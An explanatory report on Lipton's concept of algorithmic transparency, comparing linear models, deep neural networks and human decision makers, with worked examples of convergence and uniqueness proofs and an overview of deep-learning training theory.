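# Algorithmic transparency in linear models, deep neural networks and human decision makers

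## What algorithmic transparency means

Algorithmic transparency means understanding the procedure by which a decision maker learned to decide. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), gave the term this sense while sorting out what researchers mean when they call a machine-learning system interpretable. Someone with this understanding can say whether the learning will settle on an answer, what that answer will be, and whether it will work on new cases. A person can have this understanding without understanding how the finished system handles a particular case, and vice versa.

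### A lender and its credit score

Take a lender with records of past loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower, such as the number of late payments and the ratio of debt to credit limit, and the outcome: the borrower repaid or did not. The facts are the features. The lender wants a rule that turns a new applicant's features into a probability of repayment, and a common choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

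z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant b and the weights are the parameters. Because the score is a weighted sum, logistic regression counts as a linear model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression. It chose the method partly for its interpretability, according to a company report that Lipton cites.

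A learning algorithm, rather than a person at the lender, sets the weights by reducing a measure of error called the loss. In logistic regression the loss on a loan is −ln p if the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) if not. A forecast of p = 0.9 therefore gives a loss of about 0.1 when the borrower repays and about 2.3 when the borrower defaults. The average loss over all the records, plotted against the parameters, forms the loss surface (Lipton writes "error surface"). Each point on the surface is a setting of the parameters, and its height is the average loss at that setting. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface. It starts at some setting, computes the slope, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. The trained model is the formula with its parameters fixed at their final values.

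Suppose the fitted formula is z = 2 − 0.8 × (late payments) − 0.3 × (debt ratio, in tens of per cent). An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 40% scores −0.8, which gives a repayment probability of about 31%. With only one late payment, the score would be 0 and the probability 50%. This arithmetic shows exactly how the score treats the applicant, but three questions about the learning algorithm remain: why the weights are 0.8 and 0.3, whether a second run from another starting point would have found different ones, and whether the same procedure will produce a usable score from next year's loans.

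The lender may well be able to answer only one set of questions. It might have inherited a ten-line scorecard from a bank it bought, which any clerk can apply although nobody remembers where the points came from. Or it might fit a logistic regression to 50,000 columns of data. No one could read the resulting model, but a statistician could say a good deal about how the fitting will go. Lipton made this distinction in an earlier KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, where he observed that a person may understand the algorithm that created a model without fully knowing the model itself. That person might be able to judge conclusively whether the model is the best of its class, or know something in advance about how well it will generalise.

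He also conceded that most people want something else. In his experience, the demand for interpretability comes from outside the core machine-learning community, and the people asking usually want to know what is happening in the model. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* begins with one of them, a loan applicant who has been refused and wants the reasons, either to strengthen the next application or to contest a flawed premise. A theorem about gradient descent would do little for this applicant, but it matters more to the people who must decide whether to let a program refit the score every month without supervision.

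### Three levels of transparency, and explanation after the fact

Lipton treats transparency as some sense of understanding the mechanism by which a model works, and he looks for it at three levels.

Simulatability concerns the whole trained model. A person must be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. The two-feature credit score passes this test easily. "Reasonable" is subjective, but because human cognition is limited, Lipton estimates that people can disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. A model's size matters more here than its type. A linear model with enough features, or a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) with enough branches, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

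Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a medical decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. The weights of a linear model seem to meet this requirement because each looks like the strength of association between a feature and the outcome, but Lipton warns that they are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Without those features, vaccination can act as a proxy for frailty.

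Algorithmic transparency concerns whether the learning algorithm converges, whether it produces a unique solution, and whether anyone can tell beforehand that it will work on a new problem.

Lipton distinguishes post-hoc explanation from all three. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision given afterwards, and it may be useful without describing the mechanism. It can be a sentence, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most influence the output if they changed. Such accounts can mislead. A saliency map may look very different after a single pixel changes. In one system Lipton describes, the designers trained a second model on human players' explanations to put a first model's strategy into words. These descriptions can sound plausible but be wrong about what the first model does, because the training rewarded resemblance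 to human explanations.

### Lipton's verdicts on linear models, deep networks and people

In Lipton's view, linear models have algorithmic transparency. The shape of the loss surface is known, and one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet. The proofs hold only under certain conditions, and Lipton claims only that they "may give some confidence" about a model that a program retrains on new data. His caution is warranted because training can converge and the model can still fail on new cases. Credit scores, which Lipton also discusses, are an example. A borrower can improve a debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before, and in the paper's 2016 version Lipton holds that such moves do not fundamentally change the ability to repay. If enough borrowers do this, the score can lose its predictive power even if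 training converged as proved.

A deep neural network uses many weighted sums, arranged in layers, instead of one. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces the answer. Training again lowers a loss by some form of gradient descent, but the loss surface is far more complicated. Lipton argues that deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency because, although its heuristic optimisation procedures demonstrably work, "we don't understand how they work" and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on new problems. He wrote this in 2016 and qualified the point about guarantees with "at present", so later theory could change his conclusion.

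Lipton writes that "humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency." He offers no argument for this at that point, but it is easy to see what he has in mind. Nobody can step through the calculations in a loan officer's head or attach a meaning to each connection in the officer's brain. Nor can anyone write down the procedure by which twenty years of cases shaped the officer's judgement, let alone prove where it leads. People can only offer post-hoc explanations, and Lipton adds that the process by which they explain a decision may be distinct from the one by which they made it. If he is right, replacing an opaque deep network with a loan officer does not provide transparency in any of his three senses.

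Lipton says the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is uncontroversial only for algorithmic transparency. Linear models lose simulatability when they have very many features, and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. In the KDnuggets post, he imagines a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes. If it has only a handful of weights, one can fairly explain a diagnosis by saying, for example, that sugar intake and body mass raised the probability and exercise lowered it. If the evidence is spread over a million features, a summary of the few largest contributions may not describe the model's behaviour faithfully. Correlated features add another difficulty. When blood glucose is included as an input, the model shifts weight to it from sugar intake, and a feature that should count in favour of the diagnosis may even get a negative weight.

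Engineered features are columns that an analyst computes from raw data, for example by combining hundreds of measurements into a few. Linear models often need them to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. Choosing between the two kinds of model therefore often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Lipton points to his own work on clinical records, in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks (networks for data that arrive in sequence) only by losing decomposability. His argument mostly concerns inputs, however, which makes it weaker than it may appear. A deep network that reads raw measurements has meaningful inputs, but as Lipton grants in the earlier post, inspecting its individual parameters yields no simple explanation.

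### How the term has drifted

Later authors adopted Lipton's three labels but did not always keep their meanings. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) stays close to him, defining algorithmic transparency as understanding a model's training process and dynamics. Deep networks fall short because their loss surface is highly non-convex, meaning it can have low points that are not the lowest, and because training has no unique solution. For Fan and colleagues, the thing to explain is why gradient descent nevertheless performs so well.

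Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) use the term in a different sense in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of some 400 contributions. They define algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to any given output. They support this definition with Lipton's point about the loss surface, which they say lets the user understand how a linear model will act in every situation. That does not follow, because the shape of the surface determines where the fitting ends up, but the treatment of a given applicant depends on the weights found there, which vary with the data.

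Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This makes algorithmic transparency the lowest grade, given to models too complex to analyse without mathematical tools. Lipton's definitions do not require this order. The inherited scorecard is a counterexample, because a person can work through it by hand but its origin is unknown. A network of three or four units could be another if its training came with no guarantee.

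The input-to-output sense is still in use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method one main dimension of transparency. They credit Lipton for the framework, but describe algorithmic transparency as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. They apply this label to naive Bayes, which combines probabilities estimated separately for each feature, and to nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a case by its most similar stored examples. They put linear models, Lipton's own example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability. Each method gets only one label, so this does not imply that linear models lack algorithmic transparency. Still, Lipton's questions about convergence hardly arise for nearest-neighbour methods, which do almost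 no training beyond storing the data.

In policy writing, algorithmic transparency usually means what an organisation discloses to the public, a regulator or an affected person about the systems it uses. Legal transparency duties, such as those in the European Union's AI Act that Billa and colleagues mention, concern this kind of disclosure.

From here on, this report uses "algorithmic transparency" only in Lipton's sense, because the alternatives would make the comparison between decision makers less clear. Taken literally, the input-to-output sense covers any deep network whose parameters are public, since anyone can inspect every multiplication in it, even if nobody can say why the training worked. The disclosure sense has a similar defect, because an organisation can publish only what it knows.

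### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In a paper that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarises, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity that earlier debate had often conflated. Opacity can come from deliberate concealment, from the technical knowledge needed to understand a system, or from the nature of the system itself, because of the way machine-learning algorithms operate on large amounts of data.

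Concealment makes a system opaque only to people who aren't allowed to see how it works, so publication removes this kind of opacity. If the lender refuses to publish its weights, the score is opaque to applicants but may be clear to the analyst who fitted it. According to Fan and colleagues, companies have a commercial motive for concealment because an opaque product satisfies customers and is hard for competitors to copy.

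Algorithmic transparency does not help readers who lack the training to follow what they see, and they may not understand even logistic regression. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they received the results as probabilities, and in 46% when they received natural frequencies (counts such as 3 in 10). Better presentation or an expert adviser can help such readers understand.

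Neither remedy addresses the opacity that comes from the system itself, which is the kind Lipton's levels help describe. A trained model's complexity can reduce its simulatability and decomposability, but it need not reduce its algorithmic transparency. No one can grasp a logistic regression with a million weights as a finished rule, but the mathematics of fitting it is the same as for one with two weights.

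## Proofs about how linear models are trained

The mathematics is simplest for least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model to a numerical outcome. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Take one feature x, an outcome y, and three records: (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The model is y = wx, with no constant, and the learning algorithm has to find w. The loss is

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + (5 − 3w)²] = 7w² − 23w + 19.

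This is a parabola that opens upwards. Its slope is 14w − 23, where 14 is the sum of x² over the records and 23 is the sum of xy. The slope is zero only at w = 23/14 ≈ 1.643, where the loss is about 0.107. The coefficient of w² is half the sum of x², which cannot be negative, so the curve opens upwards for any set of records unless x is zero in every record, in which case it is flat.

### From a parabola to a bowl

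With several features, the parabola becomes a bowl. Let X be the table of features, with one row per record and one column per feature, and let w now be the list of weights. The list of predictions is then Xw, and the loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², half the squared length of the list of errors. Its slope is Xᵀ(Xw − y), where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. Setting the slope to zero gives the normal equations:

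XᵀXw = Xᵀy

For the three records they reduce to 14w = 23. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that, geometrically, the errors left at the minimum are at right angles to every feature column. The errors in the example are about 0.357, −0.286 and 0.071. Multiplying each by its x and adding the results gives zero, so no change in w could reduce the loss.

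The curvature of the surface in any direction d is ‖Xd‖². A squared length cannot be negative, so the surface never bends downwards, whatever the data. This makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below the surface. On a convex surface, gradient descent cannot get trapped in a hollow that is not the lowest. If it could, a straight line from the bottom of that hollow to a lower point elsewhere would descend from the start. Since the surface lies on or below that line, there would be lower points right beside the bottom of the hollow, which is a contradiction.

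A convex function can have many minima, as a trough with a level floor does. The curvature in a nonzero direction d is zero only if Xd = 0, which means that some weighted combination of the columns cancels out on every record. If no combination does, the columns are linearly independent and the minimum is a single point. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), this is the only case in which least squares is certain to have a unique solution. The condition depends only on X, so an analyst can check it before any outcomes are known.

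### How fast gradient descent gets there

Gradient descent on the three records replaces w by w − η(14w − 23), where η is the step size, so each step multiplies the distance from the minimum at 23/14 by 1 − 14η. With η = 0.05 the factor is 0.3, and a run starting at w = 0 goes to 1.15, 1.495 and 1.599. After ten steps it is within 0.00001 of the minimum. With η = 1/14 the run reaches the minimum in one step. Larger values of η overshoot the minimum, but the run still converges if η is below 1/7. At exactly 1/7 it alternates between 0 and 3.286, and above 1/7 each jump is larger than the last. With η = 0.15 the weight goes to 3.45, then −0.345, then 3.83.

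The same formula covers any number of features. The error bowl has perpendicular axes, each with its own curvature λ. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal Distill, shows that the error along each axis is independently multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size. The steepest axis therefore limits the step size, and the shallowest axis then limits how fast the overall error shrinks. If κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, the best attainable factor per step is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 100 that is about 0.98, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 115 steps. Loan data with income in dollars and a single-digit number of late payments can have a far larger ratio, which is one reason analysts rescale features before fitting.

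More general theorems do not require an exact formula. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) covers loss surfaces whose curvature is between μ > 0 and L in every direction. If the step size η is at most 1/L, the squared distance from the minimum after t steps is at most (1 − ημ)ᵗ times its initial value. Least squares has such a μ if and only if the columns are linearly independent. For a smooth surface that is only convex, the theorem guarantees only that the excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/t. Least squares with dependent columns has no unique minimum, but training still converges, and faster than 1/t. Its excess loss shrinks by a constant factor per step, which depends on the smallest nonzero curvature.

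When a program retrains a model on new data, as in Lipton's argument, a step size that worked on the old data may fail. Adding a fourth record, (4, 6), to the example raises the sum of x² from 14 to 30. With η fixed at 0.1, gradient descent converges on the old data, because each step multiplies the error in the weight by −0.4. On the new data the factor is −2, and the weight diverges. The program can easily prevent this by computing the curvature first, or by solving the normal equations directly instead of using gradient descent. The convergence guarantee for gradient descent covers retraining only if the program checks the curvature each time.

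With large datasets, analysts often use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from one record, or a small batch, at a time. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) gives an exact solution for a linear model with Gaussian inputs and a fresh record at every step. The largest safe step now depends on the curvatures of all the axes together. With N features of equal variance, it is 1/(N + 2) of the limit for full gradient descent, or a twelfth for ten features. Features with little variance hardly reduce it. Below the limit the weights settle down, but if the outcomes are noisy and the step size stays constant, they keep fluctuating around the minimum at a distance that depends on the step size. Valeyre acknowledges that the stability condition has been known in signal processing for decades.

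### Is the solution unique?

Linear independence fails whenever a file has more features than records. It also fails if the lender stores the same fact twice, such as the age of an account in months and in years. Binned values can cause a less obvious failure. According to Lipton, FICO's features include columns for such values. For example, a column might hold 1 if the borrower's debt ratio falls in a certain range and 0 otherwise. If the analyst keeps a column for every range, the columns add up to 1 for each borrower, which duplicates the constant b. Analysts usually fix this by leaving out the column for one range.

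*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* works through a small example. Two records have outcomes 1 and 2, and both features of each record equal its outcome. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Gradient descent applies the same correction to both weights at every step, so the difference between them never changes and the solution it reaches depends on where it starts. A run from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), while a run from (2, 0) ends at (1.5, −0.5). These solutions give the same predictions for the training records but different predictions for a new applicant whose two features differ. Tibshirani (2012) points out in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that whenever least squares has many solutions, some feature has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in another.

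Near-duplicates are more misleading, because the minimum is unique and the theorems apply. If one entry in the second column changes from 2 to 2.01, the unique solution becomes (1, 0). If the second outcome also changes from 2 to 2.01, the solution becomes (0, 1), so a change of half a per cent in one outcome has moved all the weight from one feature to the other. This happens because the bowl is nearly flat in one direction, so a small change in the data can move the bottom a long way. Someone who retrains such a model every month can get very different weights each time, even though each fit has a unique solution.

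Ridge regression deals with both problems. It adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so no direction is flat and the minimum is unique for any dataset. With the two identical columns, each weight is 5/(10 + λ), which tends to ½ as λ shrinks to zero. The equal split comes from the penalty, since every split of the same total fits the records equally well. With the near-duplicates and λ = 0.1, the same change in the outcome moves each weight by only about 0.002. The penalty makes the fit to the training data somewhat worse. According to *Why Momentum Really Works*, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to ridge regression, because the weights have barely moved along the flattest directions by then.

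The lasso, a popular alternative to ridge regression, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It sets many weights to exactly zero, and analysts often treat the remaining features as the important ones. The penalty is convex but not strictly convex, so it doesn't always remove a flat direction in the loss. With the two identical columns and a penalty of strength 1, the weights must add up to 0.8, and any split into two non-negative weights is equally good.

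Tibshirani proves that the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all of them make the same predictions on the training data. In his example, with five records and ten features, one algorithm returned a solution that used four features and another returned one that used three, so an analyst would have called the fourth feature important or irrelevant depending on the software. He also proves that two lasso solutions never give the same feature weights of opposite sign, and that if the features come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, even with far more features than records. Credit data largely fail to meet this condition, since late payments are counts and binned values are zeros and ones. Ali and Tibshirani (2018), in *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, extend the analysis to a wider family of penalties and to losses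 such as that of logistic regression.

Logistic regression, the lender's own method, fails in another way. Its loss surface is convex, and it has a minimum in the ordinary case, where repayers and defaulters overlap. It has no minimum if some weighted score separates the two groups perfectly. For example, suppose x is 1 for borrowers with a clean record and −1 for the others, and everyone in the first group repays and everyone in the second defaults. With the score z = wx, the loss on each borrower is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. The loss keeps falling as w increases, so it never reaches a lowest point.

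*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that in this situation gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. But their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest records. This happens because a record's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so in the long run only the nearest records matter. The result holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough.

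The convergence is very slow, however. The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so doubling the steps halves it. The distance from the final direction typically falls like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The limit is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that another optimiser, such as Adam (a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter), changes it. This matters for Lipton's argument, which starts from the shape of the loss surface, because on separable data that shape alone does not determine which solution training reaches.

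The direction of the weights determines which side of the boundary each borrower falls on, but the repayment probabilities the lender wanted depend on when training stopped. In the example above, a borrower with a clean record has a repayment probability of 73% if training stops at w = 1 and 99.3% if it stops at w = 5. A ridge penalty would restore a finite, unique minimum, and the probabilities would then depend on the strength of the penalty.

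So Lipton's claim about a unique solution is too strong for linear models in general. It is true of ridge regression, and of least squares with independent columns. In other cases, the proofs show how uniqueness fails, what the solutions still have in common, and which conditions on the data would guarantee a unique solution. This arguably still counts as algorithmic transparency, because an analyst who knows these results can tell in advance what kind of answer to expect.

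### Features, future cases and fairness

All of these theorems concern the training data, but the maximum-margin result lends some support to claims about new cases. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that this result lets researchers apply standard bounds showing that a classifier with a large margin performs well on cases it has not seen. These bounds assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training data.

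A proof of convergence does not show that the features are the right ones. Suppose we fit y = wx to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The sum of xy is zero, so the squared error has its unique minimum at w = 0, and gradient descent will find it reliably. The resulting model predicts 0 everywhere, although y = x² fits all three points exactly. If we add x² as a second feature, gradient descent will find this exact fit too, but a person has to choose to add that feature.

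The future may also differ from the past because people act on the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The association was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model for triage, it would have withdrawn that treatment, and the model's predictions would have become wrong even though nothing had gone wrong in its training. A convergence proof takes the records as given, so it cannot show whether patients were at low risk to begin with or only because doctors had treated them.

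For a similar reason, the proofs do not cover fairness. The normal equations contain X and y but no information about how they were collected. If a police force trains a crime forecast on arrests, the minimum is the best linear summary of arrests, including any bias in whom officers chose to arrest. Lipton adds that such a forecast can perpetuate the pattern by leading the force to send more officers to neighbourhoods that already have too many. His other example is hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but usually cannot write the last two into the loss, so gradient descent converges to the best answer for productivity alone.

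## Theory of how deep networks are trained

The records (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5) gave least squares a single best weight, 23/14. Suppose we now send x through two weights instead of one. A hidden unit multiplies x by a, an output unit multiplies the result by b, and the network computes f(x) = abx. It can represent exactly the same functions as y = wx, but its loss surface is different:

L(a, b) = 7(ab)² − 23ab + 19

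The slope is b(14ab − 23) in the direction of a, and a(14ab − 23) in the direction of b. Both slopes are zero along the curve ab = 23/14, where the loss is about 0.107. They are also zero at (0, 0), where the loss is 19. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls to 18.77 at (0.1, 0.1) but rises to 19.23 at (0.1, −0.1). The surface isn't convex, because (1.28, 1.28) and (−1.28, −1.28) are both minima and the loss is higher at the saddle halfway between them.

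Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, still behaves predictably here. Under the flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2ab(14ab − 23), so a² − b² stays constant. A run from (1, 0) therefore keeps this difference at 1 and ends at about (1.49, 1.10), while a run from (0, 1) ends at about (1.10, 1.49). Both networks compute 1.643x. The flow fails only from starting points with a = −b, where it converges to the saddle, and a random start has zero probability of falling exactly on that line.

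This network has many equally good settings of its weights, but they all compute the same function, and anyone who knows the starting point can calculate the final weights. This ambiguity is less harmful than the kind caused by duplicated columns in a linear model, where equally good solutions give different predictions for new applicants. Lipton's contrast between linear models and deep networks starts from the shape of the loss surface, but a non-convex surface does not by itself rule out algorithmic transparency.

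### Hard cases for small networks

Other small networks are much harder to train. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network classify every training example correctly. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

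The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely into one group. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, a solution puts item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other. Blum and Rivest represent each item by a negative example, such as (1, 0, 0) for item 1, and each listed subset by a positive example, such as (1, 1, 0) for {1, 2}. They also make the origin positive. Each hidden unit corresponds to a plane, and the negative examples that the plane cuts off from the origin form one group. If a plane cut off both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it would also cut off (1, 1, 0), which is positive. Suitable planes therefore exist only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra examples rule out other ways of using the output unit.

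This is a worst-case result about one fixed network. Blum and Rivest point out that a different network, or a different encoding of the inputs, may make the same task easy. They give an example in which the output unit computes whether the outputs of the two hidden units differ. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any examples this network can, and it can be trained in polynomial time. They left open whether training is also hard with smooth units, though they expected it to be. Later work proved a similar result for one continuous activation function.

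The theorem implies that no fast training procedure can always find perfect weights for this network when they exist, unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. A useful guarantee about training therefore has to assume something about the data, the starting weights or the size of the network.

### Exact solutions for deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, like f(x) = abx. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such networks train when they have many inputs and outputs. They first split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up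 with the modes, each mode trains separately and follows the equations of a two-parameter network. When a and b start equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u), with the solution u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value and the units of time absorb the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. If both weights start at 0.001 on the three-point data, the product takes nearly three times as long to reach a tenth of its final value as it then takes to go from a tenth to nine-tenths. Someone watching the loss might conclude that training had failed, just before most of the improvement happens.

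The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong relationships before weak ones. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the modes, the network learns only the strongest ones. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. The theory can therefore predict the order and result of learning even though the error surface is not convex.

Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a deep linear network computes only what a single layer could, so it would do badly on complex tasks. They also trained a nonlinear network on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output values generated from a tree of categories. Its learning curves resembled the exact solution, though they say the resemblance probably depends on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023) describes the gold standard as an exact solution for both training error and error on new data, at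 any depth and for data of any structure. This is still a distant goal for nonlinear networks.

### The neural tangent kernel

A different simplification keeps the nonlinear functions but assumes that the parameters hardly move. A short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so a network's output is then almost linear in its parameters θ. The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018):

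K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the rate at which the output at x changes with each parameter, at the starting values θ₀. The kernel K(x, x′) describes how training on one record affects the output for another. A small step of size η on the record (x′, y′) changes the output at x by about η K(x, x′)(y′ − f(x′)).

If the kernel stays fixed, training the network amounts to linear regression with the gradients in place of the original features. The loss surface is convex again, and the theorems for linear models apply. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays fixed when the hidden layers become infinitely wide. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarises their result as showing that the kernel in this limit depends only on the number of layers, not on the random starting weights. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training data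 sets the speed of convergence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that the average error on new data can also be predicted, given the structure of the inputs. Together, these results come close to full algorithmic transparency for a deep nonlinear network.

In this limit, however, the activity of the hidden layers barely changes during training, because each of the very many weights moves only slightly and the small changes add up at the output. The network therefore never develops internal features suited to its data, which is a large part of what real networks do during training. Simon and colleagues say that the linear approximation often overestimates how many examples a network needs, and that it bypasses the non-convex behaviour that made deep learning puzzling.

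The network f(x) = abx, whose kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, shows when the fixed-kernel approximation works. Training that starts at (a, b) = (10, 0) ends at about (10.001, 0.164), and a² + b² rises only from 100 to 100.05. Because a hardly changes, training is in effect a linear regression on b. Training that starts at (1, 0) raises a² + b² from 1 to 3.43, so a calculation with the starting kernel gives the wrong path. Researchers call the first kind of training "lazy" and training that reshapes the hidden layers "rich".

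The scale of the output can also determine whether larger networks train in the rich regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Output scale has the same effect in very wide networks, where shrinking the final-layer weights in proportion to 1/width, instead of the usual 1/√width, keeps the network in the rich regime even at infinite width.

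Theorists have solved parts of the rich regime. They have proved that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the inputs are random with a bell-shaped distribution and the outcome depends on only a few directions in the data. Simon and colleagues concede that no unified framework covers such cases. The theory is most complete for the networks least like those in use. Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, may be an exception, because some recent evidence suggests that it happens close to the lazy regime.

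### The edge of stability

For least squares on the three records, gradient descent was stable as long as the curvature, which was 14 everywhere, stayed below 2/η. A deep network's curvature changes as its weights move, and experiments in 2021 showed that in typical networks it does not always stay below this limit, even when every step uses the whole training set. Standard convergence theorems assume that it does, so they don't explain why training these networks succeeds.

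*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which an image network was trained on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, with η = 0.01. The sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, rose until it reached 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along that direction in growing jumps, and the loss went up. Next, the sharpness dropped below 200 and the bouncing shrank, whereas on a quadratic surface the jumps would have kept growing without limit. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss rose and fell over short periods but declined over long ones. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

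Cohen and colleagues explain the recovery by adding a term to the usual approximation of the surface to account for changes in curvature. With this term, bouncing along the steepest direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions. For example, the sharpness of the two-parameter network at a minimum is 14(a² + b²), which is about 48.1 at (1.49, 1.10) and 46 at (1.28, 1.28). With η = 0.0425 the limit is about 47.1, so a run can settle at (1.28, 1.28) but not at (1.49, 1.10). Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(14ab − 23)². This factor is below 1 whenever the run is off the curve of minima, and bouncing keeps it off. A run that starts close to (1.49, 1.10) therefore drifts along the curve towards flatter minima, and the bouncing dies down once a² − b² has fallen from 1 to about 0.7.

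The exact path that a large network's weights take during training is hard to analyse, so Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations and derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path. The central flow behaves like gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature, and the loss along it falls steadily even when the measured loss does not. The derivation is informal, but its numerical predictions closely match long training runs on several practical architectures, including runs with RMSProp, a close relative of Adam.

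This is probably the best answer so far to Lipton's complaint about deep learning's optimisation procedures, because it applies to ordinary networks and makes testable predictions. One important gap is that the flow covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, while large networks train on small random batches. Researchers have seen similar dynamics in that setting but have no equivalent equation. Two other important gaps are that the analysis does not explain why sharpness rises, and that an accurate account of the path does not show how the network will perform on new data.

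### Forecasts from smaller runs

Scaling laws partly substitute for proofs about how a network will perform on new data. Within a family of similar networks, the loss on unseen text falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. If the exponent for data were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about 21%. Developers can fit such a law to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one.

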